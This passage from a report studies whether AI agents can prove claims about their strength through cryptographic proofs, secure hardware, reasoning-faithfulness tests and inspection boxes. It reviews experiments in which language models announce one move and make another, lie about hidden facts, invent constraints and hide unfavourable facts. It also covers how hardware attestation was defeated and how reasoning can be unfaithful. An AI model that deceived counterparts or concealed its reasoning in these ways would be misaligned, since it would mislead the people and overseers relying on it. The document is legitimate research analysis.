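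*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains the method. The prover writes the model's computation as a set of equations, then shows that it knows values for every intermediate step that satisfy all the equations. Much of the computation is matrix multiplication, in which each entry of the result is a long sum. The checker verifies the sum without recomputing it by sending the prover a series of random numbers. Each reply halves the number of terms still in question, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. A prover that began with a false total would have to keep its replies consistent with numbers it couldn't predict, and would almost certainly fail.

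These proofs used to be very slow. According to Xia and colleagues, zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, did the same for 4,096 tokens and a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds. FlashProve, which Anthropic released with academic collaborators in November 2026, works on a model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts its speed at about 110 tokens per second.

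| System | Parameters in the model | Tokens proved per second | Hides the parameters from the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion | 2.6 | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 44 | No |
| FlashProve | 400 billion | 110 | Yes |

The three ran on different hardware, so their speeds are only roughly comparable. Proving still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model for Sable, and 72 to 94 times as long per processor for FlashProve. That is expensive for a company that answers millions of questions a day, but two governments on the brink of war would need only a handful of proofs. According to Solberg, one proof for a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents.

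Faster methods check only part of the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes one that commits to a model's whole computation in 5.8 milliseconds and then reveals a single path through the network for checking. zkLLM needed 388 seconds for a full proof. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) tested sampled proofs on a 70-billion-parameter model, but only in one run. Sampling is better suited to a customer who wants to catch a provider that cheats often than to a rival that will rely on one forecast once.

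The gaps in what the proofs cover matter more to A than the cost of the proofs. By default, a FlashProve proof covers one token, the model's most likely continuation of the text before it. B could therefore write several paragraphs of reasoning itself and prove only that the model would have ended them with a 6. Solberg notes that an optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard.

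*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes a design that works with models as companies run them, without first converting them to whole-number arithmetic, but tolerates some deviation in return. At the default settings, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every response and still pass. Song chose this threshold to catch providers that substitute a cheaper model, which changes nearly every token, but B only has to change 0.2 to 0.6. Lowering the threshold to a tenth makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much work, and one altered digit in a long reply could still go undetected.

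Song's design also keeps a provider's standing instructions to the model secret, as companies want. A can't accept secret instructions from B, because B could use them to make the agent assume that all of B's reserves are ready to fight. A also can't accept just any model, because B could train one to overrate B's army, commit to it publicly and truthfully prove that it ran. Both sides would be safer with an openly available model and instructions they had agreed on.

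B might also run the agent a hundred times and send A the most flattering answer. Sable makes this harder by deriving the model's random choices from a number that the client supplies. B could still reword its input and try again, so A should send its number only after B has committed to the input.

### Trusting the hardware instead

Secure hardware can do much of this without the extra computation. In *attestation*, a processor measures the software it loads at launch and signs the result with a key that traces to the manufacturer, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains. A can then check remotely that B's machine loaded the agreed agent. The hardware also encrypts the agent's memory, so even the machine's operator can't read it.

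In exchange, A has to trust several companies. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) lists its system's assumptions: that Intel's and NVIDIA's protections work, that NVIDIA's chips report their state correctly, and that an Intel service checks the signatures honestly. It does not cover leaks through side channels (such as timing) beyond those the manufacturers already document. Song objects that attestation merely moves trust to the manufacturer's keys and software, and that it excludes some widely used AI chips.

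Physical access is a worse problem. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that cloud companies must also protect the machines against physical attack. Security researchers extracted the signing keys from fully updated Intel servers by recording the traffic between processor and memory. They could then run a program outside the protected hardware and still pass NVIDIA's attestation. A cloud company would risk its reputation by doing this to its customers, but B could gain 40 by doing it and might own the building where its agent runs.

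A neutral host would help, and so would seals that show whether anyone has opened the machine. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that if a party distrusts the manufacturer, it may be possible to let a verifier approve the software instead, though the parties would still need to agree on one. Proofs and attestation can also back each other up, since a stolen hardware key doesn't help B forge a mathematical proof.

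### Whether the written reasoning produced the forecast

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer. A proof that covers every token can show that the model wrote this text, but not that the text explains the answer. For example, B's agent could choose 0.6 because its instructions mentioned that figure, while its written reasoning discusses supply lines instead.

Researchers call written reasoning *faithful* when it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines reasoning as faithful if anything in the prompt that affects the answer does so only through the written reasoning. One test is to alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. If A reversed every judgement in the agent's text about B's reserves, supplies and air power, and the agent still answered 0.6, then the number didn't come from those judgements.

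Many experiments put a hint in the question and check whether the model discloses using it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews this work and reports that models frequently follow the hint without mentioning it. They can also keep reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. But the review cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) replicated this effect across eleven models, but it used only simple hints and assumed that models don't hide coded messages in their text.

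This doesn't reassure A much, because an agent can repeat a number from its instructions without any of the extensive reasoning it would need to compare two armies. The written reasoning is therefore least reliable in cases like a planted forecast, and A would learn more by reading the instructions.

A good test record may not carry over to other tasks either. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites findings that faithfulness depends on the task as well as the model. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, although outside researchers have evaluated 18 frontier models. To detect unfaithfulness, *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) compares how meaning develops across the model's layers with how it develops in the visible text. A could use this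 method only if B gave it access to the model's internal states.

A can test an agent's forecasts without trusting its explanations. It could describe invented armies to the agent, some with half the artillery or a broken supply line, and check whether the forecast changes appropriately. An agent that answered 0.6 every time would fail. If the agent passed, A might reasonably use its forecasts even if its stated reasoning didn't fully reflect how it made them.

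### Inspecting one agent and facing another

B might replace its agent after A has spent weeks studying it. A might also learn things from the agent's code that B never meant to reveal. To deal with the second problem, DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that each agent put a copy of itself in a secure box, where the copies can read each other's full code but can't act on the outside world. The copies work out what each side's commitment device would do and disclose, and report only that to the original agents. If a copy tries to send out anything that the other side's device withholds, the box deletes everything inside it.

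In the running example, A's copy might learn both B's strength and where its weak point is. The box would let it report "B is strong, settle at 60" and then destroy everything else. The two sides need no mediator, because the box doesn't judge the dispute or propose terms, but they do need to trust whoever built it. One possible basis for the box, mentioned by DiGiovanni and Clifton, is *secure multi-party computation*, in which several computers jointly calculate a result without revealing their inputs to one another. Another is secure hardware. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the UK AI Security Institute has used such hardware in a pilot project to run confidential safety evaluations with Anthropic and the organisation OpenMined.

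The box protects secrets, but it doesn't stop B from submitting a fake agent. B could build a mild agent that honours every agreement and submit a copy for inspection, while a different agent commands its army. Research on programs that read each other's code has mostly assumed that each program receives the other's real code.

A could ask B to attach a proof to every later message, showing that the inspected model wrote it. This would catch B if it switched negotiators, but it can't show that B ran no other model. According to Song, the proof establishes only that the provider has a valid record of the computation, not which processor did what. B could run the inspected agent just to satisfy A, and ignore it. To rule this out, A would have to track every copy of the agent and every rival agent B owned, including any that were offline and set to start later.

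A better approach is to give the inspected agent control over something that matters. If a bank released the disputed money only on the instructions of an agent with a particular fingerprint, it would make no difference how many other agents B owned. That could work for two companies, but an army obeys its officers, and B's officers could disregard the inspected agent just as they could disregard a treaty.

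### Revealing the odds without the plan

Even without a box, B might be able to prove its forecast while keeping its plan secret. A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces the checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Arms inspectors have a physical version of the idea that is easier to follow than the mathematics.

Suppose a state agrees to dismantle a nuclear warhead. Inspectors need to know that the object in front of them is a real warhead, but the state won't let them see how it is built. They already have a *template*, a warhead that they accept as genuine, and want to know whether the new object matches it. *ZKPs* (2020) describes a procedure that uses two radiographic films:

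1. Out of the inspectors' sight, the owner exposes both films with a negative image of the template and seals each in a box.
2. The inspectors decide which box goes with the template and which with the new object.
3. Radiation passes through each object and adds its positive image to the negative already on the film.
4. If both films come out flat grey, the images have cancelled, and the object has passed.

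An honest owner's films always come out grey. The inspectors see only what they could have predicted, so they learn nothing about the design. An owner with a fake could prepare one film to match the template and the other to match the fake, but the inspectors would pair each film with its matching object only half the time. After ten rounds with fresh films, the owner would have less than one chance in a thousand of going undetected. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) demonstrated key parts of such a protocol with neutrons. The system used non-electronic detectors and never recorded the secret information.

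The method depends on the template being genuine. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) proposes a different measurement and tests it in simulations, but its method also compares the object with one that inspectors have already authenticated. If the owner supplied a fake template and then matching fakes, every film would come out grey. Inspectors might do better to take the template from a missile they choose, since a state is unlikely to keep fakes on the missiles it relies on.

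B could do something similar with a forecast. It commits to a file that contains its plan and the state of its forces, runs the agreed model on the file, and announces the result, 0.6. A zero-knowledge proof then shows that the model produces 0.6 from the committed file. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) describes a system that offers this option, with the auditor seeing only the fingerprint of the input. Wang tested it on small models and projects that a proof for GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, would take about 14 minutes if the computer proved the layers one at a time.

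This could allow some settlements that B's secrecy would otherwise prevent. When proving its strength exposed a weak point and cut its chance of winning by 0.15, a strong B withheld its evidence and fought for an expected 50. If B can prove its 0.6 chance of winning without revealing the weak point, it loses nothing by disclosing. B then gets 60 in a settlement, and A keeps 40 instead of fighting for an expected 30.

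But B would have to limit how many questions A could ask. Suppose A could also ask for B's chances if A reinforced its northern border, and then if it reinforced its southern one. If the first answer was 0.6 and the second was 0.3, A would know that B meant to attack in the south, even if every proof was perfectly zero-knowledge.

### An honest agent with false files

The warhead test measures the object itself. A proof about a forecast starts from a file that B wrote, and this makes true inputs the hardest thing for A to verify. (The argument here is this report's own, although Song comes close to it by excluding the truth of outside information from what a proof covers.)

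Suppose a weak B gives its agent files that describe a strong army. The agent reads them carefully and concludes that B would win with probability 0.6. The agent isn't lying, its reasoning is faithful, the right model ran on the committed file, and the same agent will go on to act for B. A would find no signs of deception inside the network, because the only deceiver is the owner. A weak B still gains 40 if A believes the forecast, so every weak B will do this. A forecast of 0.6 then leaves A with even odds that B is strong, just as an unverified claim did. A zero-knowledge proof can make matters worse, because it hides the file from A, who then can't notice that it lists a regiment that doesn't exist.

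B can mislead its agent without forging anything. Suppose B has held 20 military exercises, each of which it was as likely to win as a war, and won 4. It shows the agent only the records of those 4 victories. If the agent began with even odds that B was strong and assumed these were the only exercises, it would become about 99% sure that B was strong and put B's chance of winning a war at 0.595. With all 20 records, it would be almost certain that B was weak. Digital signatures wouldn't reveal the omission, since all 4 records are genuine.

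A could demand a numbered log in which B commits to each result as soon as an exercise ends. Gaps in the numbering would be obvious. This works only for exercises that B enters in the log, and only if B started the log before it had a reason to cheat.

Physical inspection does more, even if it is imperfect. Because A concedes once it is 80% sure that B is strong, its checks need to catch only three-quarters of weak Bs, even if all of them submit false files. Suppose B commits to a list of 1,000 tanks, with a location for each, and a weak B would have to invent half of them. A picks three entries at random to visit. If B is weak, at least one of the three tanks will be imaginary seven times out of eight. If B passes, A can be 89% sure that B is strong, so A concedes and there is no war. A strong B has to reveal the locations of only three tanks.

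B might drive the same tanks from one site to the next, so A would have to visit all three at once. A harder problem is that much of an army's strength can't be listed. In 1904, Russian inspectors could have counted every Japanese ship and still got the odds wrong, because they couldn't have counted training or planning. Inspectors also have no accepted template for a well-trained division, though they might have one for a warhead.

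The problem is smaller when the agent is itself the main weapon. If A and B were competing to break into each other's computer networks, B's strength would lie largely in what its agent could do. A copy of the agent could attack a test network inside the sealed box, and the box could report only how far it got. A weak agent can't fake a successful break-in. A would still have to check how many copies B could run, which again means counting physical things, in this case chips.

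### Will agents be more transparent than states?

DiGiovanni and Clifton write that computer systems could be much better than people at making their inner workings understandable to others and at making complex conditional commitments. An agent's owner can let a rival rerun the agent with different facts, as many times as the rival likes, to see what it would have decided. A government can't do the same with its cabinet meetings. Future agents may also find new ways of proving things to each other.

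They may equally find new ways to deceive each other, and it is hard to say which ability will grow faster. Copying helps the deceiver as well as the inspector, because B can make a harmless version of its agent in an afternoon and show A that one. Britain could not have built a second government to show German diplomats in 1914. States also reveal a good deal against their will, through elections, defectors and quarrelling ministers, while an agent on a secure machine may leak much less. B may also refuse any inspection, because if it uses the same model elsewhere, a flaw that A discovers could be worth more than the disputed prize. Solberg warns that even proofs are a risk when repeated, since about 20,000 of Sable's would leak a closed model's parameters.

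The hopeful view seems right about how an agent reaches its forecast. A rival can already get better evidence of which model produced a forecast from a given file than any diplomat could give of how a cabinet reached its decision. The view is much less convincing about whether the file itself is accurate. Agents will probably help most in disputes where an outsider already holds the important records. In a lawsuit over payments that passed through a bank, for example, A can compare the agent's inputs with the bank's copy. Before a war, B usually holds the best records of its own army, so A has no equally good source to compare them with.

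## How language-model agents report strength and intentions

The theory of cheap talk assumes that a rival reports whatever serves it best. Language models may behave differently because they are trained partly to be honest, sometimes miscalculate, and learn from text that contains a lot of bluffing. Several experiments in 2026 gave models a secret, or let them announce one thing and do another. These experiments mostly concern intentions and business deals, so they provide only indirect evidence about conflict forecasts.

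### Announced and actual moves in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, a model forecast its rival's next move, publicly announced a move of its own (the signal) and privately chose a move (the action), which could differ from the signal. The 30 possible moves ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only descriptions of the moves, but each move had a hidden score of up to 1,000, which Payne used to measure the gap between signal and action.

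| Model | Action matched signal | Action went further | Action fell short | Rivals rated it highly credible | Rivals rated it not credible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 71.7% | 17.8% | 10.5% | 51% | 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 75.3% | 9.9% | 14.8% | 52% | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 24.2% | 25.8% | 21% | 21% |

Rivals noticed that Gemini's signals were less reliable. The models also forecast each other's moves fairly well. Claude's forecasts were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate aggression and Gemini to overestimate it.

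The match rates are generous, because a signal counted as a match if the action scored within 50 points of it, and all the conventional moves score between 3 and 100. If a model signaled that it would recall its ambassador and then sent troops across the border, that would count as a match. The nuclear moves have scores that are further apart, so smaller departures from the signal count as mismatches.

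Payne reports that Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time when the action scored below 200, but went further than announced 70% of the time when the action scored between 200 and 500. Payne interprets this as a deliberate strategy of deception, in which Claude built trust when little was at stake and exploited it later. However, some of the pattern may come from the scoring, and some from grouping turns by the action taken, since an extreme action is more likely to exceed its signal than to fall short of it.

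It is also unclear what a model gained from a false signal. Rivals saw each signal only after the turn, together with the action, so a false one couldn't mislead them about that move and could only affect how they judged later ones. Payne describes the deception as spontaneous, but the game required a separate signal and action and described one of the leaders as cunning and unpredictable. The experiment shows that models will announce one thing and do another, but not that they do so because it benefits them.

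The signals concerned intentions, not the probability of winning. The game showed both sides the military balance on every turn, so neither had much private information about its strength to report. All three companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

Rivals sometimes badly misjudged a model by relying on its record. In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 threatened a nuclear strike on turn 18 but launched only a conventional assault. Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 tended to do less than it said and expected an all-out conventional effort next. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 announced and chose several tactical nuclear strikes. A random accident, which the game included to imitate the confusion of war, then turned the strikes into all-out nuclear war. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games but won six of its eight games with deadlines. Its restraint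 in open-ended games was a poor guide to what it would do when waiting meant certain defeat.

Payne counted 285 explicit conditional threats, and rivals de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of them. GPT-5.2 made 241 of these threats and often failed to act on them, but rivals de-escalated almost as often after its threats as after Claude's (27% against 29%). These figures can't show whether the threats had an effect, because rivals might have de-escalated just as often without them.

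Payne also concludes that high mutual credibility accelerated conflict instead of deterring it, but the evidence is one game per model. Two copies of Claude with high mutual credibility reached nuclear moves on turn 4, and their game ended on turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also had high mutual credibility, but they played all 40 turns and neither went further than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. Two copies of Gemini with low credibility reached nuclear moves on turn 1. Differences between the models explain these three games at least as well as credibility does.

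Rivals may not have time to learn each other's habits. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), agents repeatedly played a game based on the security dilemma, in which steps that one side takes for its own safety threaten the other. Agents often fought at once instead of learning about each other first. Adding a third player raised the probability of war by 16.3 percentage points.

### What buyers tell sellers about their demand

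Liang and Xu (2026) come closer to the problem of hidden strength in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the main experiment, each model negotiated against a copy of itself, 2,160 times in all. A buyer and a seller had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment. The buyer knew whether to expect sales of about 80 units or about 40, while the seller knew only that the two were equally likely.

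A high-demand buyer gains more from a deal, so a seller that recognizes one can charge it more. The buyer therefore has a reason to pose as low-demand, much as a weak B has a reason to pose as strong. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, read the buyers' messages and classified what they revealed. Separately, it also read their private reasoning and judged whether they were trying to pass as the other type. The figures below are average shares of a buyer's turns.

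| Buyer | Told the truth about its type | Avoided the subject | Made a false claim | Tried to pass as the other type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High demand | 48.2% | 47.8% | 4.0% | 13.8% |
| Low demand | 52.1% | 46.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The buyers with a reason to lie did so more often than those without one, but they still told the truth far more often than they lied. Many also revealed their type without discussing it. When buyers made the first offer, high-demand buyers asked for 77.8 units on average and low-demand buyers for 41.6, so a seller could usually infer the type from the order.

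More capable models posed as the other type more often, at a rate of 11.1% for the companies' flagship models, 6.9% for the middle tier and 4.5% for the weakest (counting buyers of both types). But the models didn't adjust their lying to the incentives as theory predicts. High-demand buyers posed as low-demand ones in 17.8% of turns when both sides were patient, but in only 9.2% when the buyer stood to lose a lot from delay. Those impatient buyers should be especially keen to hide their type, because the seller can exploit their impatience.

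Agents lied outright about their type less often than they departed in subtler ways from what they wrote in private. The classifier covered 13,023 turns by buyers and sellers. In 56.5% of those turns, it found that the agent appealed to fairness while its private reasoning was purely self-interested. Agents concealed or understated how much they expected to make in 14.1% of turns, claimed a constraint that didn't exist in 9.4%, and falsely called an offer final in 0.7%.

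The largest of these figures is weak evidence of lying, because an offer can be both fair and in the agent's own interest. An invented constraint is much closer to a bluff about resolve. Liang and Xu call the labels exploratory because no human annotators validated them. The labels also depend on private reasoning that may not show how a model reached its decision.

If rivals lied as rarely as these buyers, A could reasonably believe them. Suppose 13.8% of weak Bs claimed to be strong and the rest admitted weakness (the calculation is this report's own). A would then be 88% sure that a B claiming strength was telling the truth. That is above the 80% A needs in order to concede, so A would give 60 to every B that claimed strength, and there would be no war. A would average 57 instead of 55.

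But the owner of a weak B would then have a reason to tell the agent to lie, or to replace it with one that lied more readily, until lies were common enough for A to ignore the claim. The share of rivals that lie could also be well above 13.8%, because that figure is a share of turns, so a buyer that posed as the other type in one turn out of three adds only a third as much to it as one that did so in every turn.

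An owner can also gain by misinforming its own agent. Liang and Xu told both agents how much each side lost from delay, then calculated what the owners would earn if one side's figure was false. Five of the nine models earned more for a patient buyer when the prompts understated the buyer's patience. The buyer's agent did not have to lie, because both agents received the false figure as fact. All nine models earned the most for a patient seller when the figure was true. The buyers' gains are somewhat uncertain because the researchers identified the best figure for each model after seeing the results.

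Talk affected the outcome. When the agents could exchange only numbers, the share of negotiations that ended in agreement fell from 98.9% to 96.4%. GPT-5-mini's buyers got 41.9% of the gains with words and 51.3% without them, so its sellers had apparently used words to their advantage. Qwen3-Max's buyers got about 91% either way. These results don't show that any agent believed a lie, because the change removed honest messages too.

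### When the listener can check some claims

*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) studies conversations in which only some claims can be checked. A sender knew 12 or 24 facts about a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, and wanted some of them to look better than they were. A receiver had to estimate all of them. Half the facts could be checked, but the receiver had a limited number of checks and incurred a penalty for each one it used. The sender incurred a small penalty for each claim it made and a heavy one if a check exposed a lie.

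Five models played both roles, with 90 rounds for each pairing. The table gives the senders' scores in the games with 12 facts. Omission measures how much a sender left out, weighted by importance. The other two scores combine the importance of false claims with how far those claims were from the truth.

| Sender | Omission | Lies about checkable facts | Lies about uncheckable facts |
|---|---|---|---|
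| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Four of the five models lied, and three of those four lied more where nobody could check. Lying brought little benefit. Kimi, the most successful sender in these games, averaged 0.53 on a scale from −1 to 1, while GPT-4.1-mini, which never lied, averaged 0.47. Gemini lied about checkable facts as much as Kimi did and averaged only 0.43. The models differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of lying. Kimi's approach worked less well in the games with 24 facts, where receivers caught its fabrications more often.

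Receivers doubted many of the senders' claims, often mistakenly. GPT-5-mini's estimates departed from the sender's claims on 56% of the facts, weighted by importance, including 22% where the claim was true, so about two-fifths of its doubts were wrong. GPT-4.1-mini seldom rejected a true claim, but it lost so many points to checks that its average score as a receiver was negative. Mahmud and colleagues found that good senders tended to be poor receivers, so skill at misleading others doesn't seem to bring skill at detecting deception.

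A rerun of the game with Grok as the sender and GPT-5-mini as the receiver tested how verification changed behaviour. With no checks, Grok lied much more about both kinds of fact. When the receiver automatically learned the truth about anything Grok mentioned, Grok mostly stopped lying but left out more of the unfavourable facts. GPT-5-mini's estimates were most accurate with automatic checks and least accurate with none. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and the version without checks also removed the cost of making claims, which may explain some of the extra lying.

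Replacing lies with omissions would do little harm if receivers treated silence as bad news, as unravelling requires. But GPT-5-mini was more pessimistic about missing facts when nothing could be checked than when every disclosed fact came with proof, although silence should be most suspicious when proof is easy to provide. In the games with 24 facts and limited checks, three of the five receivers estimated missing facts to be about what they would have assumed before the conversation. That may have been partly reasonable, since a sender could leave out a good fact just because mentioning it would lower its payoff. But if A made the same mistake about a B that declined to prove its strength, a weak B could stay silent and still get a good offer.

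Grok did better as a receiver when the researchers told it which kinds of claim the best receivers had checked. Its checking costs in the larger games fell by almost 19% and its average score rose by 6.5%.

### When the agents know the truth

Even true information doesn't always lead agents to a good settlement. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) varied the information ten models had about each other and kept everything else the same. The models included GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. The experimenters supplied the information, so no agent had to decide whether to believe a rival. The results show what might happen if agents could verify each other's claims perfectly.

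In one game, a buyer and a seller bargained over a single item, knowing either exactly what it was worth to each of them or only whether some price would benefit both. When GPT-5.1 could exchange four messages, knowing the exact values raised its agreement rate from 70% to 93.3% but made the deals much less even. The average score among agreements fell from 0.84 to 0.24, on a scale where an equal split of the gains scores 1 and a 95–5 split scores 0.19.

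The split of the gains depended heavily on who made the last offer. With only two messages, one side proposed a price and the other could only accept or refuse. GPT-5.1's sellers took 97.3% of the gains when they made the offer with exact information and 0.4% when they received it. These results are very close to the prediction for a take-it-or-leave-it offer, under which a strong B has no reason to prove its strength.

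Longer talks partly restored that reason. With six messages and exact information, GPT-5.1's sellers got 74.5% when they opened and 32.6% when they didn't. Claude Opus 5.5's agreements went from very uneven to nearly equal. Grok 4.7 was an exception, since its sellers still took 98.7% when they opened.

Exact information could also prevent deals. In an auction with three buyers and three sellers, each agent submitted one price without seeing the others. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 94.6% of the possible gains when agents knew only how the buyers and sellers ranked, but 64.1% when they knew everyone's exact values. Sellers asked for more and buyers offered less, so they missed trades that would have helped both sides. Rivals who agree perfectly on the odds of a war could likewise fail to reach a settlement if each insists on most of the bargaining range.

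Erdogan and colleagues also tried a mediator that looked for the exchange with the largest total gain that both agents would accept. When the experimenters gave it the agents' true values, it found nearly the best possible exchanges. But a real mediator must get those values from the parties, and many of the weak players in Casella and colleagues' experiment hid their weakness even from a computer.

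The agents in these games sometimes caught each other making misleading claims. In one exchange, GPT-5.1 called a counteroffer "more balanced" although it raised GPT-5.1's share from 26.7% to 93.3%. The other agent objected and got a more even deal. In another, GPT-5.1 said that no beneficial trade existed, but Gemini disagreed and secured the best one available. These are only two conversations. In both, the listener could test the claim by examining the proposed terms, but A cannot test B's claim about its army that way.

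### An experiment on exchanged win forecasts

A limited search found no experiment in which language models exchange estimates of who would win a fight or back such estimates with costly signals. The running example could serve as such an experiment (the design is this report's own).

B's agent would receive the results of 20 military exercises, enough to tell with near certainty whether B was weak or strong. It would then announce B's chance of winning. A's agent would record its own forecast before and after the announcement, then offer B either 20 or 60. If B refused, a random draw using B's true odds would decide the war, and each side would lose 10.

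Because an agent can be copied, unlike a human negotiator, the experimenters could measure lying without relying on the agent's written reasoning. They would give the same 20 results to a second copy of B's agent and ask it for a forecast, with no rival or prize. If that copy gave 0.2 and the negotiating copy gave 0.6, the incentive to bargain would be the likely cause of the difference, and repeating the comparison would separate shading from random variation.

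They could also measure whether A discounted the lies correctly. If half of weak Bs claimed to be strong, A should be 67% sure that such a claim was true. If all weak Bs did, A should be only 50% sure. An agent that went to 90% in both cases would be too trusting, and one that stayed at 50% when few rivals lied would be ignoring useful information.

Different versions of the game would then test the remedies that theory suggests.

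| What B can do | What a weak B should do | Predicted chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| Make a free claim | Claim to be strong | 50% |
| Burn 10 to support the claim | Burn nothing, because A would ignore it | 50% |
| Claim strength and accept an 80% risk of having to fight | Admit weakness | 40% |
| Claim strength, bet 100 on winning and accept a 44% risk of having to fight | Admit weakness | 22% |
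| Make a claim that A's inspectors test, exposing 7 in 8 false ones | Claim to be strong | 0 |
| Prove its strength, if it is strong | Stay silent | 0 |

In the third and fourth versions, a weak B does equally well by lying and by telling the truth. The experimenters should set the risks slightly higher, so that honesty is clearly better for it and a small mistake doesn't undo the result. The second version would be a useful test of whether a model wrongly concedes to a B that burned 10. A model trained on human writing might do so, because people in Quek's surveys tended to find expensive threats more credible.

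About 400 weak Bs in each version would be enough to estimate the rate of lying to within five percentage points. The experimenters should repeat the game with several models and with different instructions, since an agent told only to maximize its owner's share may lie more than one also told to be honest. They should also present the game sometimes as a war and sometimes as a lawsuit, in case a model has learned how countries are supposed to behave in a crisis and acts that way whatever its incentives.
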